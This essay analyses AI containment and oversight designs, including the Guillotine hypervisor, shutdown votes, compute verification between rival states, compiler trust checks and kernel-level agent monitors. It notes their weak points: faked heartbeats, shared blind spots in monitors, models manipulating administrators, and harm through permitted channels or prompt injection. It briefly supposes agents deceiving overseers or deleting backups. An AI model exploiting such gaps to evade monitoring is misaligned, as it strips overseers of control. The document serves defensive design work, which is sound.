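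At the microarchitectural level, Guillotine runs the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores. On an ordinary server, a hypervisor shares cores and caches with the virtual machines above it, so a program can learn about the hypervisor by measuring the traces it leaves there. In Guillotine, each group of cores has its own memory and caches, and no wire leads from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. Through control lines that run from the hypervisor's cores to the model's, a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read or change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, wipe its caches or cut its power. It can also lock the model's memory so that the model cannot add new executable code.

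The software level runs on the hypervisor cores and controls everything that enters or leaves the model. The model cannot directly use the network, the disks or even the graphics processors that do most of its computing. Instead, it writes each request into a small region of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core, which examines the request and passes it to the device if it seems reasonable. Mickens and colleagues call each such channel a port. In the running example, every tool call would go through a port.

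This hypervisor doesn't have to divide cores among competing guests, so it can be simpler than a commercial one. Mickens and colleagues want a formal proof that it is correct. It identifies itself as a Guillotine system whenever it opens a network connection, so the computer at the other end can treat the connection as suspect. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine systems, to keep two models from improving each other.

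The physical level consists of a control console, a set of kill switches and a misbehaviour detector. The policy level consists of laws that would specify how to build such systems, require dangerous models to run on them and provide for inspections.

### Isolation, votes and inspections

Guillotine can hold a model at six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens | What it takes to reverse, besides the administrators' votes |
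|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model can use its ports, and the hypervisor examines every request | Nothing |
| Probation | The console restricts inputs or outputs, or orders extra logging | A command |
| Severed | No port works, but the model's cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them | A command |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnecting the cables |
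| Decapitation | As offline, but the switches damage the cables | New cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores, cables and cooling | A new installation |

Despite its name, the severed level is a software state, and someone standing next to the machine could not tell it from normal operation. Only the last three levels make a visible change.

The control console is an administrator's machine with its own wires to the hypervisor cores. Before it loads a model, it uses remote attestation to check that the silicon and the hypervisor software are genuine. It then receives alarms from the detector and orders changes to the model's level. The hypervisor can move the model to a stricter level without the console, but never to a looser one.

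Seven administrators share control of the console. At least five must agree to relax the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. The administrators vote through a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds keys.

The console and the hypervisor cores also send each other a regular signal, or heartbeat, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving it. Nobody has to notice the missing signal and decide what to do. However, a captured hypervisor could presumably keep sending heartbeats, just as a captured monitoring service can keep sending "healthy". A crashed console also takes the service down, and anyone able to interrupt the signal can do the same.

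Attestation covers the chips and the software but not the room that houses them. Mickens and colleagues worry that a model could persuade a technician to tamper with the hardware or install more of it. They therefore want casings that resist tampering and show traces of it, and periodic visits by human inspectors to check the casings, look for added hardware and make sure the kill switches still work. Their precedents are inspections under nuclear weapons treaties and audits of organisations that issue security certificates for websites.

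### What Guillotine trusts

Mickens and colleagues place the following in Guillotine's trusted computing base:

- the silicon that separates the model from the hypervisor
- the hypervisor software
- the physical safeguards, which include the console and the kill switches
- the misbehaviour detector

They describe the administrators as partially trusted, since the voting rules are meant to tolerate a few who are corrupt.

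The detector, like the monitoring service in the running example, judges what the model does. Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box that receives observations and returns a verdict. They sketch what it might contain, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs or a program that interrupts dangerous patterns inside the model, but they don't estimate how often it would be wrong. A formal proof would be hard to extend to the detector because such a proof needs an exact specification, and Mickens and colleagues leave the definition of rogue behaviour, which they call subtle, to others.

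Nearly everything else in the design protects the detector or acts on its verdicts. If the detector misses a harmful action, the console receives no alarm and the seven administrators have no particular reason to vote.

Guillotine is a proposal written for a workshop on operating systems. Mickens and colleagues built and measured nothing, and they acknowledge that their discussion is speculative because the kind of AI it concerns did not yet exist. No implementation seems to have followed.

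There is little published criticism of the design. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, drew attention to the lack of robust technical means to enforce many proposed AI safety policies, which is the gap the design is meant to fill. Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* reports a reading group discussion at a company that sells hypervisors for AI workloads. The group liked the idea of a simpler hypervisor but found the destruction of data centres closer to science fiction than engineering.

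Edera has a commercial interest in the subject, but two of its objections are sound regardless of who makes them. The first is that sending all traffic between the model and the graphics processors through hypervisor cores could slow the model badly. Mickens and colleagues give no figures for this. The second is that a model can do harm without escaping, through the channels it is allowed to use, for instance by writing a convincing email. An agent with permission to change code or manage servers could do harm this way, and Guillotine's only defence against it is the black-box detector.

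### What an unplugged cable can establish

Suppose the operator wants to know whether the example server is cut off from the internet. The server can report that its network connection is disabled, but an attacker who controls the software can send the same report with the connection open, so the middle fraction in the odds formula for the "healthy" message is again 1. If the operator walks up to the server and sees that its only network cable is unplugged, the fraction is close to 0, because no program can send data through an unplugged cable.

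The observation also avoids two problems of software monitors, the need for a list of known good values and the semantic gap. A chip without power runs no programs, so nobody has to work out whether its programs are harmful.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, relies on this view in a plan for governments that want the option to halt dangerous AI development. Under the plan, monitoring mechanisms in data centres would check that nobody uses the chips for prohibited training. Somebody might get around these mechanisms, and even if nobody did, suspicion between rival states could ruin the agreement. More intrusive checks could include full visibility into the work each chip does, or the network taps and recomputation used in mutual checks. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. The inspectors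 wouldn't need to trust the other side's software or chip makers.

But they can't tell from an unplugged cable what passed through it the day before, or whether a second cable runs behind the wall, which is why Guillotine's inspectors also look for added hardware. Nor can they tell whether copies of the model exist elsewhere. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, and Barnett thinks a state may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous one. Somebody also has to be in the room. The operator of a rented server has to rely on a report again, either a photograph or the cloud provider's word.

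The main drawback of disconnecting a chip is that it also stops the chip's useful work. Barnett notes that states would give up the economic benefits of running AI models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that shutdown is difficult when a system is spread over many machines or performs a critical task, such as driving, that something else must take over. Investigators may also lose evidence, because main memory normally loses its contents without power. That is a good reason for Guillotine's severed level, at which the hypervisor can still read the model's memory.

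In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) object that switching off a whole chip also stops any harmless work on it and creates a single point of failure. They propose circuits that slow a graphics processor by restricting its access to its own caches and memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

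An operator could slow a chip this way on mere suspicion, when cutting the power would seem excessive, and would save money compared with a shutdown. But a slowed chip still computes, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether it is running at full speed. Ma and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot alter the chip's circuits, and if the order to slow down comes from outside, the chip must verify it cryptographically. The operator therefore again relies on a hardware root.

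### Hurwicz on guards who have something to lose

Anyone with access to an unplugged cable can plug it back in, so the people with access matter too. Economists have studied how rules hold when their enforcers may also break them, and Hurwicz asked in his Nobel lecture whether this must lead to an endless series of guards.

Hurwicz counts a rule as successfully enforced if breaking it is less attractive to people than keeping it. This has to be true of the guards as well as those they guard. If every guard needs another guard, the supply runs out, and letting one guard watch several others only helps until that guard has no time left. The lecture describes several ways in which the series might nevertheless end:

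- A physical device may need no guard. Hurwicz's examples are spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit, and an island too far from shore to swim, where some tribes left offenders without a boat. Hurwicz considered this perhaps the least important way.
- Some guards may be people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or respect to restrain others. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and thinks they are rare but real, for example among judges.
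- Voters can remove officials who fail to supervise the guards below them. The guards in turn watch the voters, as the police do, so nobody stands outside the system.
- Self-interest may be enough. In one case, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials ended it with a sting operation, which advanced their own careers and protected them from blame.
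- Three guards may watch one another in a circle. This works if watching someone succeeds in making that person honest, which is the very thing in doubt.

Each of these depends on an assumption about people. The second needs honest people to reach positions of power. The third needs free elections and voters who find out about the corruption and care about it. The sting needed officials who expected to gain more from exposing the bribes than from taking a share of them. Hurwicz relies on "casual empiricism", meaning ordinary observation without statistics, and concludes only that corruption all the way up is possible but not inevitable, and that whether a society can enforce a rule depends on who lives there and what they want. Hurwicz gives Prohibition in the United States as an example of a rule that was never effectively enforced.

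Applied to one of Guillotine's administrators, the criterion looks like this. Suppose somebody offers a bribe worth $B$ for a vote to relax the isolation. The administrator would lose $L$ if caught, and the chance of being caught is $q$. Refusing is the more attractive choice for a purely selfish administrator if

$$qL>B$$

The operator can raise $L$ with contracts and criminal penalties. Raising $q$ requires someone to look for bribes and report them, and that person could also take a bribe, so the regress returns. Hurwicz's cases don't remove the regress, but they explain why someone further along might have a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on another guard.

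A chip can't have reasons of this kind, since it has no career to protect and no fear of prison. That is an advantage of ending the chain with people. But having such reasons also makes people vulnerable in a way that a chip isn't, because others can change what they do by changing what they want or believe.

### Deceived, bribed or mistaken

Guillotine's designers recognize this vulnerability and include a model that manipulates its own administrators among the threats. Ordinary human failings may be just as dangerous. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) points out that people may have trouble assessing an AI system, and may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits when they should shut it down. Commercial pressure could create that temptation even if the model deceives no one.

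The voting rules are meant to protect against a corrupt or mistaken minority. An attacker has to win over five of the seven administrators to relax the isolation wrongly, and also needs five to block a justified tightening, because any three honest administrators can tighten it. But only three administrators are needed to shut down a harmless model, and they can keep it shut down because the other four are one vote short of relaxing the isolation.

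Suppose each administrator has a 10 per cent chance of being on the wrong side of a decision, independently of the others. If $X$ is the number on the wrong side, the chance of a dangerous outcome is

$$P(X\ge 5)=\sum_{k=5}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{7-k}\approx 0.00018$$

or about 1 in 5,700. The chance of at least three being wrong, which is enough for a needless shutdown, is about 2.6 per cent. With a simple majority of four for every decision, both figures would be about 0.27 per cent. The asymmetry makes the dangerous error about fifteen times rarer and the merely expensive one about nine times more common. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, that seems a good bargain. An operator whose agent sorts invoices might not think so.

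The calculation depends heavily on the administrators' independence. If there is a 1 per cent chance that something misleads all seven at once, the chance of a dangerous outcome is at least 1 per cent, more than fifty times the figure above. All seven learn about the machine through the same console, so a false display could mislead all of them, much as malware on a bank customer's laptop can display a successful check. A detector that misses an attack leaves all of them uninformed. If one company employs all seven, they may share its wish to have the model running again by Monday. Mickens and colleagues don't require the administrators to come from different organisations or to have separate sources of evidence. Either requirement would make the quorum a stronger safeguard.

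Voting also does not address how rarely people check. Tamper-evident casings help, because an inspector who finds one intact in June has evidence that nobody has opened it since the last visit in January. The heartbeat also covers the time between visits, in a different way. But a casing shows only whether somebody opened it, not what the model did in those months. People who want to know that have to read a great deal of material.

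According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site, over three visits, to investigate the July incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. They had so much to review that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the three said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

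A reader who commented on Schneier's notice in 2025 had predicted that people would, out of laziness, let an AI run its own containment. The investigators had a better reason to rely on AI, but the effect on the chain of oversight is similar. When people depend on AI agents to read the evidence, they also depend on the computers that run those agents. The last check is then partly back inside a machine, possibly one less well protected than the machine under investigation.

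Institutions can share a weakness, just as seven administrators can. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries an October 2026 Reuters report, describes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid being too critical, which in Hurwicz's terms works against enforcement.

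The outside evaluators that AI companies pledged to admit in 2026 would mostly see the upper layers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of what OpenAI's assessors may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems but doesn't mention firmware, chips or data centres. It is less clear which layers the external auditors promised in that year's White House accord would see, because Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see. Evaluators with access to the upper layers could test whether a monitoring service judges an agent well, but they would have to rely on the company or on the hardware's own attestation to know whether the layers beneath it are sound.

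## The view that mutual checks can replace a single root

On one view, the components that monitor an AI service can check one another in a circle, so the operator doesn't have to trust any of them absolutely. A shutdown vote by seven administrators is a good safeguard as long as no single deception misleads them all, and the same condition matters here.

Every finite monitoring system contains a component that nothing watches or a loop of components that watch one another, and engineers who hold this view choose the loop. An attacker who controls every component in the loop can still make all their reports agree, but these engineers argue that the loop is harmless if its components are unlikely to fail together.

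Suppose two monitors inspect each other, a sound monitor always reports a corrupt one, and two corrupt monitors cover for each other. If both report no fault, the operator knows that either both are sound or both are corrupt. Suppose, for example, that each monitor has a 2 per cent chance of being corrupt. If the two are captured independently, the chance that both are corrupt after clean reports is only about 0.04 per cent. If they share a design, so that an attacker who captures one also captures the other, the chance is still 2 per cent. The operator can't tell from the reports which case applies, because they are the same in both.

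### What three monitors are worth

Now suppose that three monitors watch for the same kind of failure and each misses 10 per cent of cases. These numbers are illustrative too. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a failure is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001$$

or 0.1 per cent. Now add a fault that disables all three at once 2 per cent of the time. In the other 98 per cent of cases they miss independently, as before, so the chance becomes

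$$0.02+0.98\times0.001=0.02098$$

or about 2.1 per cent, some twenty times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Chance that every monitor misses |
|---|---|
| Three monitors, no shared fault | 0.1% |
| One monitor, disabled 2% of the time | 11.8% |
| Three monitors, shared fault 2% of the time | 2.1% |
| Four monitors, shared fault 2% of the time | 2.01% |
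| Three monitors, shared fault 1% of the time | 1.1% |

The second and third monitors are worth having even with the shared fault. A fourth adds almost nothing, but halving the shared fault nearly halves the total.

The calculation also assumes that the operator acts on a single alarm. An operator who waits for alarms from two of the three monitors misses 2.8 per cent of failures, even without a shared fault. But an operator who acts on every alarm will investigate almost 3 per cent of harmless cases if each monitor raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of them.

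Independence is hard to achieve even when nobody is attacking. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for it in the 1980s with programs that different developers had written to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, another was more likely than usual to fail on the same input. One plausible reason is that several competent programmers can make mistakes on the same difficult part of a specification.

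If there is an attacker, the 2 per cent is the chance that somebody finds the shared fault. Anyone who finds it can use it whenever they like, so the failure is no longer a random event.

### Recomputation between rivals

The most detailed recent design for mutual checks on AI hardware is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The design assumes that rival states have agreed on rules for AI, such as lists of approved models and forbidden uses. The "prover" owns a data centre and claims to follow the rules, and the "verifier" wants evidence that it does. Each is a government that works with its own companies and has the best hacking abilities in the world.

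Neither side would accept a chip that the other had made. Cankaya also advises against trying to build one that both would accept. Researchers in nuclear arms control have attempted this for three decades, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The design therefore works without such a chip:

1. Optical splitters copy the traffic between the AI servers and the outside world to a network tap, a small device that observes a connection.
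2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets and sends out only the hashes. Each hash is a commitment. It reveals nothing useful about the data, but the prover cannot later present different data that match it.
3. Both sides receive the hashes. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the verifier's tap is not leaking anything else.
4. The prover stores the data, together with a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.
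5. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover must supply the data behind them to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
6. Those computers have at least three separate trusted computing bases. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each checks the data against the hashes, repeats the AI computation and screens the result for forbidden uses.
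7. The computers compare their results. If they agree, a very short report leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. A repeated computation that gives a different output is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

The verifier's device might hide stolen information in tiny variations of its light signal. The prover therefore places a gateway on the line, which converts the light to an electrical signal and retransmits it as new light with altered timing. The verifier must then guard against the gateway, so a splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with what it sent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies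 the same principle inside the tap, where processors belonging to parties that distrust each other check one another's hashes.

Repeating a large model's computation requires powerful processors, which are too complex for either side to secure. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted device give such a processor the inputs but withhold the prover's claimed output. Without access to that output, a corrupt processor can match it only by doing the computation correctly.

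### What both sides still have to trust

The design removes the need for a digital component that both sides trust, but both still rely on its analog parts. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres with fused cores, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Other parts let light through in one direction only, and enclosures stop signals from bypassing the taps. If an inspection would destroy a part, the inspectors can replace it without warning and take the original to a laboratory.

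Each side must also trust its own processors. Both sides need guards, cameras and sensors to control who enters the building and what they touch. The design assumes that the servers can communicate only through the tapped connection, apart from leaks too small to matter. Cankaya thinks hidden channels can realistically be kept below a few kilobits per second but not eliminated.

Mutual checks therefore still depend on glass, walls and guards, much as an inspector's confidence that a cable is unplugged depends on being in the room. Unlike unplugging the cable, mutual checks let the servers keep working during the inspection.

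The design also assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so the risk of exposure deters it just as the risk of punishment deters Hurwicz's guards. A state that no longer minds exposure can ignore the system. Even one that fears exposure can build a replica and rehearse an attack in private until it works reliably.

### What sampling can and cannot find

Random checks keep the system affordable. If a share $p$ of all computations breaks the rules, and every check of a violation detects it, then $n$ random checks find at least one violation with probability

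$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When one computation in a thousand is a violation, 3,000 checks find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. That number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so checking takes a smaller share of the computation as the data centre grows.

Cankaya estimates the computation needed for a backup plan based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation ran as declared without revealing its private data. An existing system took 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In a fleet of 200,000 processors that handles about 17 billion requests a day, 100 processors could produce around 11,000 proofs daily. If none failed in a day, a verifier could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that violations made up less than 0.028 per cent of requests. By extrapolation, each proof for a model a hundred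 times larger would take ten times as much computation.

That share is small, but 0.028 per cent of 17 billion requests a day is nearly 5 million. Sampling suits a treaty, because a secret programme has to be large before it matters, but it would be a poor way for the operator of the example server to catch an agent that deletes the company's backups once.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to be ready within weeks or months. The design is still a working draft, and some of its parts, such as a device with hard-wired logic that strips hidden signals from network traffic, do not exist yet. Cankaya also leaves open how to install and power the taps securely, how to raise an alarm when mutually distrustful processors produce different results, and how many faults to tolerate. The limit on faults matters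 because a malicious device can leak one bit of information each time it deliberately produces a wrong result.

### Objections to the design

Cankaya published *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* as a draft to attract criticism. In the online discussion, one reader argued that exact repetition is much harder to achieve than it looks. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A single unpredictable component in the software would spoil the comparison. Companies would have to freeze or rebuild their software, and might prefer to move important work to unmonitored machines.

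Cankaya replied that software for running trained models usually gives identical results under fixed conditions. In Cankaya's tests, results were truly unpredictable only where parallel operations could finish in varying order. The prover would mainly have to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. The critic accepted this for running models but not for training them, because each training step depends on the state left by earlier steps.

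False alarms are a more serious problem. Programs can check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether somebody used it for fraud takes judgement, and Cankaya expects AI inspectors to supply some of it. Commenters objected that a cheater could hide among the inspectors' mistakes. The earlier guarantee depended on a day with no alarms, but suppose an inspector wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. Then 11,000 checks a day produce about 11 false alarms. Cheating at 0.028 per cent adds about three real ones, and the verifier can't reliably tell a day with 14 alarms from an unlucky day without cheating.

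According to the draft, it is difficult to tell a malfunction from malice. It calls for testing to learn what typical false alarms look like and an agreed procedure for investigating them, but it does not work out the procedure. One critic thought engineers could probably find a way to capture the evidence, but couldn't see what anyone would build to solve attribution.

Another reader pointed out that the scheme fails if a state can build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about, so the parties would at least need a chip-tracking method they both trust. Cankaya agreed and called this a largely political problem outside the scope of the draft.

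The most important objection for the running example is that the draft considers only human adversaries, not the AI model itself. A model with harmful aims could act through permitted channels, and its traffic would match every hash because the records would be accurate. The threat of exposure might not deter it either. If the agent on the example server issues a destructive command, three uncompromised computers that repeat the computation will all produce the same command, so a person or another system still has to recognise that it is destructive.

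### Checking one compiler with another

Mutual checks have a longer record in the tools that build software. Thompson's corrupt compiler could add code to a program without that code appearing in the program's source. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a defence that uses a second compiler. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a few sentences, and Wheeler developed it into a 2009 dissertation.

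Let $A$ be the compiler under suspicion, in the form that the machine runs, and let $s_A$ be its published source code. An earlier "parent" compiler, with source $s_P$, supposedly built $A$. Let $T$ be an unrelated compiler, and write $c(s,X)$ for the program that compiler $X$ produces from source $s$. The check has three steps:

1. Use $T$ to compile the parent's source, which gives $B_1=c(s_P,T)$.
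2. Use $B_1$ to compile the source of the suspect compiler, which gives $B_2=c(s_A,B_1)$.
3. Compare $B_2$ with $A$, bit by bit.

The first step usually produces machine code that differs from the original parent's, because $T$ works differently. But $B_1$ and an honest parent come from the same source, so they should behave alike and produce the same file when they compile $s_A$. If $A$ contains a hidden addition that its source doesn't describe, $B_2$ will lack it and the comparison will fail.

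The method requires the parent compiler to always give the same output for the same input. If the compiler inserts a date into each file, for example, it can cause a harmless mismatch. $T$ must also compile the parent's source correctly.

Under these assumptions, a match proves that $A$ corresponds to its source, but not that the source is harmless. Wheeler mentions a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly inserted usage-reporting calls into the programs it compiled, and says the method would not typically detect that sort of thing. People still have to read the source, but no longer have to inspect the machine code.

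The operator must assume only that $T$ contains nothing that would affect this test. It may be slow, or even malicious in other ways. The computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files have to meet the same condition. To avoid detection, an attacker must also corrupt the second compiler so that it reproduces the same hidden addition. The defender can choose that compiler after the attack, repeat the test with several others or write a new one. Three monitors in a fixed installation don't give the defender this advantage.

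Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small, deliberately corrupted one. The test detected the corruption. Knight and Leveson's finding that two programmers may well make the same mistake does not undermine this result, because two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same elaborate hidden code by accident.

In a mailing-list message titled *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) objected that the problem extends up and down the whole chain of trust until people accept something on "blind faith". Wheeler answered that one can define "compiler" broadly enough to include many other components. That extends the check to more layers, but each new test still runs on some machine. More generally, Wheeler argued that everybody has to trust others, and that the real problem was the lack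 of an independent way to verify what they supply.

### Starting from 357 bytes

Another group of engineers has addressed the same problem by shrinking the program that starts the build process. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how the developers of Guix, a free operating system, replaced several prebuilt tools in 2023 with a 357-byte program that converts pairs of typed hexadecimal digits into the bytes they represent. The program's own source consists of such digits with explanatory comments, so a patient reader can check all 357 bytes against it by hand. The developers therefore treat the program itself as source code.

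This seed builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds the next, and so on up to GNU Mes, a simple C compiler. The more usual process can then build the rest of the system. The seed doesn't remove every prebuilt program, since it needs a kernel to run on, and the 2023 change kept a prebuilt program that directs the builds. Wheeler also lists a January 2026 project by Laurent Huberdeau that starts a set of C tools from the POSIX shell, a standard command language with many independent implementations.

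A tiny seed is still a root, though an unusually easy one to inspect, and mutual checks can support it. Developers rebuilt Mes on three Linux-based systems, using three major versions of GCC, and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomed this as the first publicly acknowledged use of the method by others, but thought it increased confidence only to a limited extent. The three systems shared many components, and all three compilers were versions of GCC. The developers later added a test with a different compiler, tcc, and hoped to use a more varied set in future.

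### When agreement is evidence

The Mes test shows why counting monitors isn't enough. An operator has to ask what a single fault could reach:

| What the monitors share | How they can fail together | What the operator should vary |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | One dishonest employee, government order or stolen signing key affects every product | Companies with separate owners, factories and, for rival states, governments |
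| Design | The same library or circuit has the same flaw | Separately written software and different types of processor |
| Tools | A corrupt compiler alters everything it builds | Compilers with separate origins |
| Staff | One bribe, stolen password or mistaken belief affects every installation | Separate teams with separate access |
| Evidence | All monitors judge the same incomplete record | Different sensors and routes for the data |

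Different brand names don't guarantee independence, because two brands can contain the same chip or the same open-source code. Cankaya requires independently sourced components and as little shared code as possible, but the three computers in that design all get their data from the same tapped connection. If the prover finds a way around the tap, their records will match but be incomplete. Timed questions about the contents of the servers' memory could provide a second source of evidence, but nobody seems to have shown that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's over a network.

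When three unrelated computers repeat a calculation and get the same long answer, the match is hard to explain unless they calculated correctly. Their agreement on a one-word verdict of "harmless" is weak evidence that the verdict is right. The three machines may well run the same screening program, since their outputs must match exactly, and any blind spot in that program will affect all of them. Three different screening programs would help, but they would disagree about borderline cases, and people would have to settle those.

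Diversity has drawbacks besides the price. Someone has to maintain and update three designs. Extra monitors can make a false report less likely, but each additional computer that handles secret data is another place from which the data could leak, and in Cankaya's design even a few leaked bits could matter.

An operator can test for common blind spots by planting known failures. With the illustrative figures above, about 1 of 1,000 planted failures should get past all three monitors if their misses are independent, and about 21 if they share the 2 per cent fault. The test covers only failures that somebody thought of planting, so the operator also needs evidence about the monitors' owners, components and build tools, which doesn't come from the monitors' reports on one another. Mutual checks therefore replace the root with an assumption that the monitors won't fail together, and that assumption,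 like a root, needs support from outside the group.

On the example server, three more copies of the monitoring service would protect mainly against crashes. The operator would gain more by adding one monitoring service from another company. This service would use a different language model, run on a separate machine under separate administrators, and observe the agent's network traffic without going through the first server's kernel.

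## First point of difference: what a monitor near the hardware can see

A second monitoring service on another machine would be hard for the agent on the example server to tamper with. But programs encrypt most of their network traffic, so a service that only watches the network would see little beyond addresses, times and sizes. A monitor close to the hardware has a similar weakness, because the kernel can record that a program opened a file or made a connection, but not what the user asked the agent to do or why the agent needed the file.

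*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) rates this trade-off for several places where an operator could put a monitor. A library inside the agent's own software gets "medium" for resistance to bypass and "very high" for its view of what actions mean. A kernel monitor, which has no access to the user's request or the agent's reasoning, gets "very high" for resistance and "low" for meaning. These ratings are Errico's judgement, not measurements, but engineers who built monitors into hypervisors met the same trade-off long before AI agents existed.

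### The semantic gap

Security rules refer to files and programs, but a hypervisor has direct access only to memory, the processor's registers and the operations of devices. *SoK* (Jain, Baig and colleagues, 2014), a survey of monitors that inspect a virtual machine from outside, calls this mismatch the semantic gap.

Even listing the programs in a virtual machine takes several steps. The monitor's designer reads the Linux source code to learn how the kernel lays out its record of each program. The monitor then finds the start of the kernel's list in memory, interprets the bytes there as a record, and follows an address in that record to the next one. Jain and colleagues cite a typical running kernel with a core set of 29,488 data structures of 231 types. A new version of Linux appears every two or three months and may change the layout of these structures.

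The resulting list is accurate only if the kernel's records are. Linux uses one structure to list programs and another to decide which runs next, so a rootkit can hide a program from the list without stopping it. The monitor is safe outside the virtual machine, but it relies on data that the kernel can alter, so the kernel is still partly monitoring itself. Jain and colleagues found that every existing solution to the semantic gap implicitly assumed that the watched operating system was benign, which often directly contradicted the reason for monitoring it.

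They therefore split the problem in two. The "weak" semantic gap is the engineering task of turning raw memory into files and programs when the operating system behaves as expected, and they considered it largely solved. The "strong" semantic gap is the same task when an attacker is using the operating system to mislead the monitor, and they knew of no solution. A monitor can look for contradictions between two of the kernel's structures, but sometimes the kernel doesn't keep the information needed for this. For instance, Linux's queue of outgoing packets doesn't record which program sent each one. Copilot and HyperCheck largely avoided the semantic gap because they checked for changes in code and tables that should always stay the same, which takes little understanding of what the data mean.

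An AI agent adds another gap above this one. Even a perfect list of files, programs and connections doesn't show whether the agent is doing what the user wanted. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which every request to the kernel is legitimate. A tool may return well-formed data that contains hidden instructions to the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent may write to a file it has permission to change, using content from a memory entry that an attacker planted earlier.

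### Five recent designs for AI agents

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on what is visible from the kernel. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. To track which later events may stem from the agent, it marks the agent's process and spreads the mark by fixed rules. A new process inherits the mark from its parent, a marked process marks every file it writes, and a marked file marks every process that reads it. When a marked process ends, its parent is marked too.

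In the main test, the agent started a script that wrote a temporary file. Another process renamed the file, and an unrelated program later read it. Langfuse, which logs what an agent's software reports about itself, recorded nothing after the script. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each of its two versions on each of two types of processor. It slowed a workload of repeated process and file operations by 0.2 to 3.5 per cent on average. Because Cui and colleagues designed the scenario and knew the correct chain in advance, the test shows that the rules work reliably, but not how often they would link harmless events to the agent. Agent-Warden doesn't follow network connections or interpret prompts.

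PunkGo records actions at a higher level. It is an ordinary program, tested on Windows 11, though *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) calls it a "sovereignty kernel". Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which rejects those outside an agent's permissions and logs the rest. The log is a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that makes any later change to an entry detectable.

Zhang tested five properties of PunkGo, and all five held. In one test, Zhang altered a stored entry directly, and its hash no longer matched the log. In another, PunkGo logged all 15 permitted actions and rejected all 5 forbidden ones. The median delay per action was between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second. A proof that a log of 10,000 entries contains a particular entry was only 448 bytes.

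These results show that the log is hard to alter unnoticed, but not that its entries are true. An agent runs commands outside PunkGo and then submits hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of the submission, but not whether the command ran as described. It also doesn't confine the agent, so an action that the agent never reports leaves no entry. Zhang acknowledges this and compares PunkGo to the public logs of website certificates, which record an issuer's claims without checking them.

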